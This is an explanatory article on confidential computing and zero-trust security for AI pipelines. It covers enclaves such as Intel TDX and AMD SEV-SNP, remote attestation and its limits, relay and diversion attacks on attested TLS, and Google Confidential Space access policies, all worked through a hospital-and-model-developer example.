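# Confidential computing enclaves and zero-trust security for AI pipelines

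## What are enclaves and zero trust, and what do they protect in an AI pipeline?

Confidential computing lets a program run on somebody else's computer without the computer's owner being able to read or alter the data while the program works on it. The processor sets aside an isolated space for the program, called an enclave or trusted execution environment (TEE), and keeps all other software out. Zero trust is a rule that a system must judge each access request on fresh evidence, and not grant access merely because someone is on the right network or holds the right laptop. Both ideas originated outside AI, but they suit it because training and running a large model usually takes rented machines, and the model, the data and the machines often belong to three different organisations.

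### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use in memory while a program processes it. Encryption has long protected the first two. But a processor ordinarily cannot compute on encrypted data, so a program has to decrypt the data before working on it, and anyone with full control of the machine can then read it in memory.

In a cloud, the customer does not have that control. A cloud company runs many customers' virtual machines (VMs, software imitations of a whole computer) on one physical server, managed by a program called the hypervisor. Processors traditionally let more privileged software access everything running beneath it, so the hypervisor could read every customer's memory. According to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's version of the technology, a software bug, a malicious insider or a stray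 crash dump could each expose a customer's data, often without leaving a trace. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, makes a similar point in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), and adds that this lack of protection kept some customers with sensitive data out of the cloud.

The standard definition of confidential computing, from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, is the protection of data in use by computing in a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). "Attested" means that the environment can prove to an outsider what it is running. The Consortium requires hardware because a breach in one layer of a computer can undo the protections in every layer above it, and the chip is the lowest layer.

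Homomorphic encryption is another way to close the gap. It lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it. In its comparison, the Consortium found that homomorphic encryption hides the data well but cannot by itself show that the machine performed the right calculation, and that it runs far slower than an enclave. For models with billions of parameters, the slow speed alone nearly rules it out.

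### Enclaves and the trusted computing base

According to the Consortium, an enclave gives some assurance that outsiders cannot see or change the data inside it, or change the code. Outsiders include the host's operating system and hypervisor, the administrators, the cloud company, and anyone who can touch the hardware. Whether enclaves protect against people with physical access is disputed. ANSSI points out that chipmakers exclude physical attacks from the security they promise, and concludes that confidential computing makes attacks harder but will not stop a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack.

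The processor encrypts the enclave's data whenever it leaves the chip for main memory and decrypts it on the way back, using a key that no software can read. A hypervisor that reads the memory gets only ciphertext.

An enclave's protection still depends on its trusted computing base (TCB), which is all the hardware, firmware and software in which a single flaw could defeat the security of the whole system. In an ordinary cloud VM, the TCB includes the cloud company's firmware, operating system and hypervisor. Enclaves are designed to remove these from the TCB, and they come in two sizes that do so to different degrees.

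Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single process. *Intel SGX Explained* (Costan and Devadas, 2016) describes the aim as protecting a computation on a machine where all the privileged software may be malicious. According to Intel's developer guide, the software in an SGX enclave's trusted computing base (TCB) consists of a small runtime system, the developer's own code and the libraries it uses, which is little enough to review carefully. However, developers must split their program into trusted and untrusted halves. Many preferred frameworks that put a whole application in the enclave, and ANSSI notes that this loses the advantage of a small TCB. SGX is also poorly suited to programs that need a lot of memory, and it does not support GPUs, which do most AI work.

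A confidential VM puts the boundary around a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. This makes the TCB larger, but existing applications run without changes. AMD introduced the first version, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), in 2016, with a separate memory key for each VM. Encryption hid the memory's contents, but a malicious hypervisor could still overwrite them with junk or restore an older copy of the ciphertext. The current generation, SEV-SNP, prevents both attacks. According to AMD (2020), a VM that reads a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. The processor records each page's owner in a table and lets only that owner write to the page.

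Intel's counterpart, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), places a small Intel-signed program between the hypervisor and the protected VMs, and the hypervisor must go through that program to create or schedule one. Cheng, Ozga and colleagues (2023), in *Intel TDX Demystified*, spell out what a customer has to trust:

- Intel's processors, and the modules that Intel signs;
- Intel's online service for the certificates used in attestation;
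- everything the customer installs inside the VM, down to the operating system.

Intel publishes the source code of its TDX module, but the customer must still trust that the signed version matches it. ANSSI also warns that cloud companies often supply the firmware that boots a confidential VM and the virtual security chip that records the later stages of booting, which puts some of the operator's code back inside the boundary of what the customer must trust.

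An enclave protects only data in use, so the customer still has to encrypt disks and network traffic. AMD recommends full disk encryption for this reason. Neither AMD nor Intel guarantees that an enclave will keep running, because the hypervisor still allocates processor time and can always withhold it.

### Zero trust

Organisations used to defend the edge of their network and let anyone inside move about fairly freely. An attacker who got past the firewall could then go from system to system. The Jericho Forum, a security group, publicised the case against relying on that edge in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. The usual reference today is a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), SP 800-207, in which Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, tell the defender to assume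 that an attacker is already on the network. They set out seven tenets, which come to this in plain words:

1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. The organisation secures all communication, whether or not it stays on the organisation's own network.
3. Access lasts for one session, carries the fewest privileges that the task needs, and does not open any other resource.
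4. A changing policy decides on access. It looks at the state of the requester's identity, application and device, and sometimes at behaviour or the time of day.
5. The organisation monitors the integrity and security of all its machines and software, and trusts none of them inherently.
6. The system checks identity and permission before every grant of access, and keeps checking while the session runs.
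7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its systems and traffic, and uses it to improve the policy.

The paper calls these an ideal that few will reach in full. It uses the term "subject" for a program that requests a file as well as for an employee who does, and most subjects in an AI pipeline are programs.

Three components apply the tenets. The policy engine decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access. The policy administrator carries out the decision, for instance by issuing a credential for the session. The policy enforcement point sits on the path between requester and resource, and opens or cuts the connection. For example, when a training job requests a dataset, a gateway in front of the storage holds the request while the policy engine considers which job made it, what software the job runs, how recently that software was patched, and whether an attack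 is reported to be under way. If the policy engine grants access, the administrator issues a short-lived credential and the gateway lets the job through.

Whatever lies behind the gateway forms what Rose and colleagues call an implicit trust zone. They compare it to the departure area of an airport, where everyone has passed the checkpoint and nobody checks again. The designer's task is to make that zone as small as possible. (Their document also uses the word "enclave", but for a group of resources behind one gateway, such as a data centre. It has nothing to do with protected hardware.)

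### Where the two ideas meet, and where they part

Rose and colleagues want the policy engine to weigh the software versions, integrity and patch level of the machine making a request, and they expect a monitoring system to supply this information. On a rented server, whoever controls the server can falsify the reports the engine relies on. Remote attestation offers better evidence because the hardware signs a record of the enclave's initial contents, and the operator cannot forge the signature without breaking the hardware's protections.

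According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), Intel provides the means to check that an attestation report comes from a genuine Intel platform, but leaves customers to compare the report's contents with their own security policy. In zero-trust terms, that comparison is the policy engine's job. If a key server then releases a decryption key only to workloads that pass, it acts as the enforcement point. Intel's product documentation calls attestation critical for zero-trust deployments.

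An enclave also shrinks the implicit trust zone in a way that a gateway cannot. Once a gateway has let data through to an ordinary VM, the host's administrators are in the same trust zone as the data. Using a confidential VM instead removes them from that zone.

Enclaves and zero trust can each exist without the other. A company can check every request and issue only short-lived credentials, yet still process its data in ordinary VMs whose memory the cloud company can read. Another can run a flawless enclave that accepts requests from anyone on the internal network, or that has a permanent password in its configuration file. Zero trust keeps re-examining the requester, whereas an attestation report describes the machine at one moment. *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, a practitioner's essay, points out that the report does not prove the machine is in the same state five minutes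 later. Confidential computing also requires trust in the chipmaker. A policy engine can refuse a chip with outdated firmware, but it cannot check whether the chipmaker kept its signing keys safe.

Marketing blurs the difference between zero trust and confidential computing. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* uses "zero trust" mostly to mean that the customer need not trust the host machine. That is what confidential computing is meant to provide, and it is only part of zero trust as NIST describes it.

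### The hospital, the developer and the cloud company

Suppose a hospital has ten years of patient records and wants a model that predicts which patients will need intensive care. A developer owns a proprietary medical model that would do this after further training on those records. Neither has enough computing hardware, so they rent it from a cloud company. Their project passes through the usual five stages of an AI pipeline, and each stage has something worth stealing or tampering with. A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it has learned.

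| Stage | What happens | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The hospital extracts and cleans the records, and labels which patients went into intensive care | Raw records, labels, cleaned dataset, database credentials |
| Training | A job on the cloud company's machines adjusts the developer's weights to fit the dataset | Dataset, training code and settings, starting weights, intermediate copies of the weights, storage credentials |
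| Evaluation | The partners test the model on records that they kept out of training | Test records, evaluation code, scores |
| Packaging | The developer encrypts the finished weights and bundles the serving code into a container image, a file with everything the program needs to run | Final weights, their encryption key, the image, signing keys, credentials for the image store |
| Serving | Doctors send in patients' details and receive predictions | Prompts, outputs, logs, weights and key in memory, users' credentials |

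Unencrypted data in memory is most exposed during training, when the hospital's records and the developer's weights stay on the same machine for days or weeks. Some assets need protection from tampering even if they aren't secret. If someone flips labels in the dataset or edits the evaluation scores, the hospital may end up with a dangerous model without anything leaking. Every stage also uses credentials, and a thief who has one may not need to attack anything else.

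According to ANSSI, an enclave does not keep its starting code secret, because the processor needs that code unencrypted to launch it. To hide training code, a developer can start the enclave with a small, public loader that fetches it in encrypted form.

Here is what each party wants to hide, and from whom:

- **The hospital** wants to keep its records, and later the doctors' prompts, the model's outputs and any logs that contain them, from the cloud company and from the developer.
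- **The developer** wants to keep the weights, their key and the training code from the cloud company and from the hospital. A copy of the weights is a copy of the product.
- **The cloud company** has less to hide in this project. It wants to keep both tenants' code away from its own management systems and from other customers' data, which is the job that ordinary virtual machines already do.

An enclave directly addresses only one of these worries, that the cloud company could see everyone else's secrets. It does not by itself protect the hospital and the developer from each other. If the developer's serving code copies every prompt to the developer's own server, the enclave will run that code, and the cloud company will not be able to notice. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a guide to deployments of this kind, therefore excludes two threats from the protection: a malicious image from the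 model's provider, and an application that logs what users send it.

The hospital and the developer have to agree beforehand on which code may touch the data, and then make sure that only that code receives the keys. NVIDIA suggests that they can do this without reading all of each other's source code, by agreeing on particular signed files, permitted network connections, logging rules and a policy for releasing keys. For code that handles patients' data, the hospital may reasonably ask for more, such as a source review or an outside audit.

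## What does remote attestation prove?

Before the hospital sends its patient records to the cloud, it wants to know that the confidential VM receiving them is running the training code the hospital approved. Remote attestation can provide a signed record of what the VM started with, but that record proves less than the word "attested" suggests.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, set out the usual vocabulary in RFC 9334 (2023), its architecture for remote attestation. It assigns three roles:

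- The **attester** is the system under examination, here the confidential VM. It produces evidence, which in practice means a quote: a signed set of measurements, or hashes, of its software and configuration.
- The **verifier** checks the evidence. It needs the chipmaker's certificates to judge the signature, and reference values, which are the measurements that the right software ought to produce.
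- The **relying party** acts on the verifier's result. Here it is the hospital's key server, which either releases the key to the records or refuses.

The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows that result to relying parties. In the background-check model, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which asks the verifier to check it. The passport model saves each relying party from contacting the verifier, but the result can go out of date before it is used. Google's attestation token follows the passport model. The hospital could also run its own verifier, making it both verifier and relying party.

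### How a register records a boot sequence

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string. As a machine boots, each component measures the next one before starting it. If the measurements sat in ordinary memory, a malicious kernel (the core of the operating system) could replace its own measurement with that of an honest kernel. So the hardware keeps them in special registers that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend a register, by this rule:

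```
new = H(old || measurement)
```

Suppose the register starts at zero and the machine loads a boot loader, a kernel and an application, with measurements b, k and a. The register ends up holding H(H(H(0 || b) || k) || a), where H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end.

A toy example shows why this detects changes. It replaces H with a simpler rule that multiplies the old value by 3, adds the measurement, and keeps the last two digits. The approved measurements are 12 for the boot loader, 30 for the kernel and 45 for the application.

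| What the machine loads | After the first component | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved components: 12, 30, 45 | 12 | 66 | 43 |
| Altered kernel: 12, 31, 45 | 12 | 67 | 46 |
| Kernel and application swapped: 12, 45, 30 | 12 | 81 | 73 |

Simple addition would have given 87 in both the first and the last row, so it would have missed the swap. But the toy rule can still be defeated, because an attacker with the altered kernel could load an application whose measurement is 42 and bring the register back to 43. A cryptographic hash prevents this, because nobody knows a practical way to find a measurement that brings the register to a chosen value.

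The register's final value alone does not show which components went into it, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recomputes the value from the log and compares it with the one in the signed quote. The log needs no protection of its own, because an altered log would produce a different value.

### A quote from an Intel TDX machine

In Intel TDX, the version of confidential VMs introduced earlier, the quote has these main fields. The descriptions follow Intel's *Attestation tokens and claims* (2026).

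| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | Measurement of the TDX module, Intel's program between the hypervisor and the VM |
| MRTD | Measurement of how the VM was built and what it initially contained, typically its firmware |
| RTMR0 | Measurement of the firmware's configuration |
| RTMR1 | Measurements of the operating system's loader and kernel |
| RTMR2 | Space for measurements of the operating system's applications |
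| RTMR3 | Reserved for special uses |
| REPORTDATA | 64 bytes that software inside the VM chooses |

The four RTMRs are registers of the extendable kind. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a technical report by a Greek security company, traces how a quote comes about. Applied to the hospital, the steps are these:

1. The hospital's key server picks a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce, and sends it to the VM.
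2. Software in the VM creates a pair of keys, hashes the public key together with the nonce, and asks the TDX module for a report with that hash in REPORTDATA. Only software on the same machine can check this report.
3. The VM passes the report to the quoting enclave, a small SGX enclave that Intel signs and the cloud company runs outside the VM. The quoting enclave signs the report's contents with its attestation key, which it derives from a secret fused into the chip. The signed result is the quote.
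4. The attestation key carries a signature from another key, which is specific to that processor. Intel issues the certificate for the processor's key.
5. The verifier follows the chain from Intel's root certificate to the processor's key, from there to the attestation key, and finally to the quote. It looks for revoked certificates, compares the measurements with its reference values, and checks that REPORTDATA matches the nonce and the public key.

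RFC 9334 does not cover the local exchange between the VM and the quoting enclave. Sardar, Fossati and Frost criticise this omission in *SoK* because it leaves Intel's mechanism only partly described.

The nonce shows that the evidence is fresh. Without it, the cloud company could record a good quote in March, replace the VM's software in June, and replay the old quote. The hospital can use the public key to encrypt the key to its records, so that only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it.

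A valid signature doesn't prove that the machine is fully patched and securely configured. Intel's verification service, Trust Authority, compares the platform's version numbers with Intel's latest security information and returns a status. "UpToDate" means fully patched, "OutOfDate" means that the platform lacks the latest security patches, and several values in between mean that it still needs a settings change or software hardening. The hospital must choose which statuses to accept. It must also check the debug flag, because in debug mode the hypervisor can read the VM's private memory. Intel warns customers never to give such a VM a secret.

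### The exact guarantee

If every check passes, the hospital may conclude the following:

> After the hospital chose its nonce, a genuine Intel processor with this TDX module and firmware level was running a confidential VM whose initial contents matched these measurements. If the hospital also checked REPORTDATA, software in that VM holds the private key that matches this public key.

Remote attestation is reliable only if nobody has broken the chip or stolen its keys. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that attackers with physical access have forged TDX attestation. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, found that the integrity, freshness and secrecy properties fail for the trusted computing base that Intel claims once the model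 includes the platform's initialisation. Customers therefore have to trust more than Intel lists.

The hardware signs REPORTDATA without interpreting it, so the quote shows only that software in the VM supplied the hash in that field. Whether the VM generated the private key itself, from good random numbers, and gave nobody a copy depends on the measured code. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) make this point about AMD's equivalent field in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, citing a fault in AMD's Zen 5 processors, some of which could return insufficiently random numbers while reporting success. A VM that built its key from such numbers could pass attestation with a key that an attacker might guess.

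### What does not follow

A measurement identifies code but doesn't show that the code is secure. If the developer's training program has a bug that lets a maliciously crafted patient record take it over, its hash still matches the one the hospital approved. A harmless security update, however, changes the hash, and the verifier will reject the improved version until someone supplies a new reference value. According to *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t*, the infrastructure for keeping such values for every combination of firmware, boot loader and kernel largely doesn't exist. The essay cites an IDC survey in which 84% of IT leaders called validating attestation their biggest obstacle to adoption.

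The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens to the VM after measurement. An attacker who exploits a running program changes its memory but need not extend any register. If the hospital requests another quote an hour later, it will get a fresh nonce with the same measurements. Repeated attestation won't reveal the hijacked process, but it does help if the cloud company has swapped or rebooted the VM, or if the firmware level has changed. It can also catch new files if the kernel measures them as it loads them.

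The hospital also can't learn from the measurements who owns the machine or where it is. The same software in a genuine VM in a stranger's garage would produce the same measurements with an equally valid signature. Sardar (2025), in *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, notes that in every public cloud the customer depends on the cloud company for the machine's identity, and that the company is the only source for its location. So a hospital that must by law keep patient records in its own country relies on the cloud company's word that the machine is there.

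A matching hash shows that the firmware is the version the verifier expected. This is reassuring only if someone trustworthy has examined that version, and how far outsiders can examine it is partly an empirical question.

### What CENSUS could check on Google Cloud

CENSUS tested remote attestation in April 2025 on early-access Google Cloud machines with Intel TDX processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Its engineers wanted to see whether an outsider could predict the values in a quote. They took a standard Ubuntu 24.04 image, bundled the kernel, initial file system and boot settings into one file, and launched it in a confidential VM. Then they compared the values they expected from the boot log with those in the quote.

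RTMR1, the register for the loader and kernel, matched exactly, which is encouraging because the customer supplied the kernel bundle. The engineers did not compute RTMR0 in advance because it varies with events during boot. The registers for later stages stayed at zero, as expected when the firmware starts such a bundle directly, so they contain no evidence about applications. The hospital's training code would need some other protection, such as a kernel that measures each program or a disk check whose expected result is part of the measured bundle.

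The layers beneath the customer's own software were harder to check. CENSUS could reproduce MRTD, the firmware's measurement, with a tool that Google provides. But Google had not published the firmware's source code, so CENSUS concluded that customers must either accept it blindly or undertake serious reverse engineering. The hospital can establish that it got the same firmware as Google's other customers, but not what that firmware does. *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs* (2025) found that all the major cloud companies keep control of critical parts of the software that customers must trust.

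CENSUS treated the TDX module's MRSEAM value as a black box because Intel had given outsiders no way to rebuild the module and reproduce that value. CENSUS did rebuild the quoting enclave from Intel's published source, and the resulting hash matched that of Intel's signed version.

The study also found that Intel could sign an altered quote and the certificate chain would still check out. Intel keeps a copy of a root secret from each processor, and can use it to derive the private key that certifies the attestation key. CENSUS calls such a forgery unlikely, and there is no sign that Intel has done it. The report advises customers to inspect the measurements themselves. That guards against a careless verifier, but it wouldn't help if the chipmaker forged a quote containing the expected measurements.

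A customer who uses a verification service adds another party to trust. Intel Trust Authority, for example, receives a quote and returns a signed token with its findings. CENSUS warns that a customer who doesn't compare the token with the original quote has moved the root of trust from the hardware to an online service. The risk is real, as its engineers found an unintentional bug during their tests and reported it to Intel.

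The token includes the web address of its signing key, and a forger could substitute the address of his own key. Intel therefore advises customers to fetch the certificates from its published address. A properly signed token can also list policies that the VM failed to meet, so a program that checks only the signature may release the hospital's key to a VM that failed them. Customers can instead verify quotes themselves with Intel's published certificates, as CENSUS also did. This takes more work but leaves the verification service out of the trusted computing base.

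### Relay and diversion attacks

Even a sound quote is of little use if it came from a machine other than the one the client is connected to. Most secure connections use Transport Layer Security (TLS), which starts with a handshake. The client and server exchange public values and use them to compute a shared secret, and the server signs the exchange with a private key. Both sides then encrypt their traffic with keys derived from the secret. Attested TLS adds a quote so that the client can also check the server's software.

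The usual design puts a hash of the server's public key in REPORTDATA. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) explains how this stops two simple attacks. If an attacker presents a genuine quote from a server of his own, the key doesn't match. If he forwards encrypted traffic to the real VM, he learns nothing, because the keys and the readable data stay inside that VM. Two other attacks can still succeed.

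In a **diversion attack**, the attacker redirects the hospital's connection to a different machine whose attestation key he has stolen. According to the IETF draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a key from any one machine in the world is enough. He can then sign a quote with the right measurements, and the hospital cannot tell that it reached the wrong machine. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (2026), Sardar, Moustafa and Aura analysed Intel's design for attested TLS and a draft IETF standard, and found both vulnerable to diversion. Both send the quote in place of the ordinary certificate, and so lose the usual check of whose server it is.

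In a **relay attack**, the attacker poses as the server, forwards the hospital's challenge to the genuine VM, and passes its genuine quote off as his own. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet examined protocols that send the quote during the handshake, and tested seven choices of what to put in REPORTDATA. They used ProVerif, a tool that searches a formal description of a protocol for attacks while treating the cryptography itself as unbreakable. Sardar and colleagues list the seven:

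| Value in REPORTDATA | Who uses it |
|---|---|
| The random number in the client's TLS greeting | none listed |
| A separate attestation nonce from the client | none listed |
| An "early exporter", a value that TLS derives near the start of the handshake | none listed |
| The server's public key | none listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | none listed |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated design |
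| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | Version 06 of the IETF draft |

Sardar (2026) reports in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, a message to the IETF's TLS group, that all seven lacked even the weakest of the three properties tested, which was that the quote be tied to the secret that client and server share. None of the values contains that secret. An attacker can see a nonce and forward it, so a quote that contains only a nonce fits the attacker's connection as well as any other.

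The designs that include the server's public key are considerably stronger, because the attacker must first obtain the matching private key. NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes such a case in Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in confidential VMs. The attacker must extract the short-lived TLS key through physical access, a side channel (such as the timing of computations) or a flaw in how the processor runs instructions ahead of time. The Cocos AI vulnerability affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel machines, and no patch existed when the record appeared in March 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), an entry in another database, gives a severity of 7.5 out of 10 and rates the attack as local and highly complex.

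An attacker who can read the VM's memory at will has largely beaten the enclave already, since he could take the patient records directly. But the server's private key can also leak in other ways, for instance through poor random numbers or because someone generated it outside the VM. The memory protection may then be intact, and attestation ought to stop an attacker who uses the key to impersonate the server. Sardar argues that a protocol that fails whenever this key leaks adds little to ordinary TLS and gives a false sense of security.

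Sardar and colleagues go further and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, because a flaw in it scored 7.5, higher than several attacks on the hardware. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because the database's own analysts had not scored the flaw. Some of the hardware attacks on the list also have no score, since chipmakers treat physical attacks as out of scope.

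The companies and projects affected responded quite differently:

- **Cocos AI** publicly acknowledged the attack in February 2026. Its post *TLS and TEEs* sets out the design's limits, and in August it published two more advisories, both critical. One concerned a bug that let the client accept AMD evidence with an empty REPORTDATA field.
- **Privasys**, another vendor, retired attestation during the handshake in two of its software libraries in September and moved it to after the handshake.
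- **The Confidential Computing Consortium's** attestation group archived its vulnerable implementation in July.
- **Edgeless Systems** published an advisory in July that conceded the relay attack. Sardar and colleagues still considered its Contrast product vulnerable in September.
- **Meta** appears on the same list of products that remain vulnerable, and the researchers' timeline records no acknowledgement from it. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system without finding the relay attacks; according to Sardar, its review did not use formal methods.

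Vendors outside the list took a calmer view. In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026), an engineering executive at the confidential computing company Anjuna, accepts the finding but blames one way of tying attestation to a connection rather than the hardware. He has a commercial interest, since he presents Anjuna's design as safer, but the distinction is sound because the attestation quotes in these attacks can be genuine.

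The editors withdrew the IETF draft standard in July 2026. By then, some of them had proposed a successor that changes the value in REPORTDATA and adds attestation after the handshake. Sardar and colleagues object that the new value still contains no shared secret. They also see no reason to keep the earlier round of attestation if the later one provides the protection. The IETF has not settled the question. Its separate draft *Intra-vs-post* (2026) records the working group's arguments on both sides.

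After the handshake, the client and server share a secret, and both can derive a value from it for the VM to put in REPORTDATA. Attesting at this point prevents a relay, which uses two connections with different secrets, because the genuine VM's quote would not match the hospital's connection. It does not prevent diversion, where the attacker can sign whatever the hospital expects. To detect diversion, the hospital needs evidence of which machine it has reached. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organisation that owns a machine vouch for it cryptographically, so that a client can reject a genuine enclave on a stranger's hardware. The hospital would then have to trust that organisation, which in a rented data centre is usually the cloud company, to keep physical attackers away from its machines.

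## How does Google Cloud Confidential Space release data only to approved code?

Instead of writing its own verifier and running its own key server, the hospital could use Google's Confidential Space, which does most of this work. It runs a single program in a confidential VM and gives that program access to encrypted data only if remote attestation shows that the program and the operating system beneath it match what the data's owner approved.

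### Roles and components

According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space overview*, people in three roles take part:

- A **data collaborator** owns protected data and decides which code may use it.
- The **workload author** writes the program and packs it into a container image.
- The **workload operator** runs the program in its own Google Cloud project, usually with full administrative rights over the project's machines, disks and network rules.

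One party can hold several roles. If the developer writes the training program and rents the machines that run it, the developer is both author and operator. It is also a data collaborator alongside the hospital, because it owns the weights. Google is the cloud company in this case and holds none of these roles. For the highest security, Google recommends assigning the roles to separate parties that do not trust each other. When the developer holds all three, little besides the hospital's access policy keeps the developer's administrators from accessing the patient records.

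Confidential Space has three components. The workload is a container that runs on Google's hardened operating system inside a confidential VM. The attestation service is the verifier, either Google Cloud Attestation or Intel Trust Authority. The protected resource is whatever the data collaborator guards, such as a storage bucket or an encryption key in Cloud KMS, Google's key management service.

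The operating system needs hardening because an operator can normally get into its own VM in many ways, such as logging in over SSH, changing the startup scripts or pushing a software package. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview*, Google has disabled all of these in the image. The image runs one container and then stops. Its system partition is read-only, and the kernel checks what it reads from there against a hash that attestation covers. The downloaded container is stored on a separate partition, encrypted with a key that lasts only until the next boot. Swap is off, so the system never moves memory contents to disk.

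### One training run, step by step

Before the run, the hospital encrypts its records with a data key, encrypts the data key with a master key in Cloud KMS, and uploads the encrypted copies. It creates a service account, an account for a program instead of a person, and lets it read the encrypted records and use the master key. It then sets up a workload identity pool, a Google service that exchanges identity tokens from elsewhere for Google credentials. The hospital configures the pool to accept only tokens that come from Google Cloud Attestation and meet a condition the hospital writes. A program whose token passes may act as the hospital's service account. The developer does the same for its weights.

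The run then goes as follows:

1. The developer starts a confidential VM from the Confidential Space image. It names the container to run in the VM's metadata, a set of settings that the operator controls.
2. Google's firmware starts the boot loader, which starts the kernel. Along the way, they record measurements in a virtual Trusted Platform Module (vTPM), a security chip that Google imitates in software. Programs can only extend its registers, as with the RTMRs in Intel TDX.
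3. A program called the launcher reads the metadata, downloads the container image, and measures the image and its settings into a register.
4. The launcher gets a quote from the vTPM and sends it to Google Cloud Attestation, together with the log of measurements.
5. Google Cloud Attestation checks the quote against the log and returns a signed token. The token lists its findings as claims, such as the container's hash and the type of hardware.
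6. The training program presents the token to the hospital's identity pool. If the token meets the condition, the program receives a short-lived access token for the hospital's service account.
7. The program downloads the encrypted records, asks Cloud KMS to decrypt the data key, and decrypts the records in the VM's memory.

The program repeats the last two steps with the developer's pool to get the weights. The master keys stay in Cloud KMS, so the hospital releases only the data key. Nobody has to store a password to the hospital's data in the container or on the VM. The developer's administrators can start the VM, but they cannot use the hospital's service account themselves without a token that has the right claims.

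In zero-trust terms, the identity pool is the policy engine, and Cloud KMS and the storage service are enforcement points. The launcher fetches a new token every hour, so the pool can reject a job if Google has stopped supporting its operating system image since the last check. This only blocks further access, so a program that has already decrypted the records keeps them in memory even if the hospital later tightens its condition.

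The developer must also keep its weights out of the container image. Confidential Space does not control who can read the image, so Google tells image authors to assume that everyone can.

### An access policy, claim by claim

Google's *Securing ML models and Intellectual Property using Confidential Space* is a tutorial in which one company lets another run its model without handing over a copy. The hospital's condition below extends the sample policy in that tutorial:

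```
assertion.swname == 'CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE' &&
assertion.dbgstat == 'disabled-since-boot' &&
'STABLE' in assertion.submods.confidential_space.support_attributes &&
assertion.hwmodel == 'GCP_INTEL_TDX' &&
assertion.submods.container.image_digest == 'sha256:APPROVED_DIGEST' &&
size(assertion.submods.container.cmd_override) == 0 &&
size(assertion.submods.container.env_override) == 0 &&
'training@developer-project.iam.gserviceaccount.com'
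    in assertion.google_service_accounts
```

The `&&` signs mean that a token must satisfy every line.

| Claim | What the hospital requires |
|---|---|
| `swname` | The VM booted a Confidential Space image that passed Google's validation |
| `dbgstat` | The image is the production version, which keeps the operator out |
| `support_attributes` | Google still supports this version of the image |
| `hwmodel` | The VM runs on Intel TDX |
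| `image_digest` | The container is, bit for bit, the one that the hospital approved |
| `cmd_override`, `env_override` | The operator changed neither the container's start command nor its environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts |
| `google_service_accounts` | The VM runs under the account that the developer agreed to use |

Google labels each production image with support attributes. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images*, the newest image has the attribute LATEST for about a month, and Google monitors an image marked STABLE for vulnerabilities for about six months. An image with only USABLE is out of support. A hospital that required LATEST could lock out its own training job halfway through, because the job's image loses that attribute when Google publishes a new one. Google therefore recommends requiring STABLE. Google will not start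 automatically removing STABLE from expired images until April 1, 2027, so a policy that requires it may admit an image more than six months old before then. Google can remove the attribute early if someone discovers a critical vulnerability.

The `hwmodel` line excludes AMD machines, which matters to a customer who distrusts Google. The possible values of `hwmodel` also include `GCP_SHIELDED_VM`, a Google VM with measured boot but no memory encryption. Without this line, the hospital would rely on Google Cloud Attestation to reject such a VM.

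Google's documentation is inconsistent about some of these values. *Attestation assertions* lists `dbgstat` as `enable` for a debug image and `hwmodel` as `INTEL_TDX` for Intel machines, while *Attestation token claims* lists them as `enabled` and `GCP_INTEL_TDX`. A wrong `hwmodel` value would only lock out the hospital's own job, but a rule that rejects the `dbgstat` value `enabled` would let through a debug machine that reported `enable`. It is safer to require the production value of `dbgstat`, which is the same in both documents. A sample token that Google Cloud publishes also contains no override claims, so the hospital should try its condition on a token from a test run before relying on it.

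### How a loose policy fails

Google publishes the Confidential Space image in a production version and a debug version. The debug version enables SSH and gives the operator root access, meaning full control of the operating system. Both versions produce a token whose `swname` is `CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE`.

If the hospital checks only `swname` and the container's digest, the developer's administrator could start the approved container on a debug image. The pool would grant access because the code is approved, and the administrator could then log in and copy the decrypted records out of memory. Checking `dbgstat` prevents this. Requiring STABLE also prevents it, because debug images have no support attributes, and the policy in Google's tutorial relies on the STABLE check alone. Requiring both adds one line to the policy and makes the intention clear.

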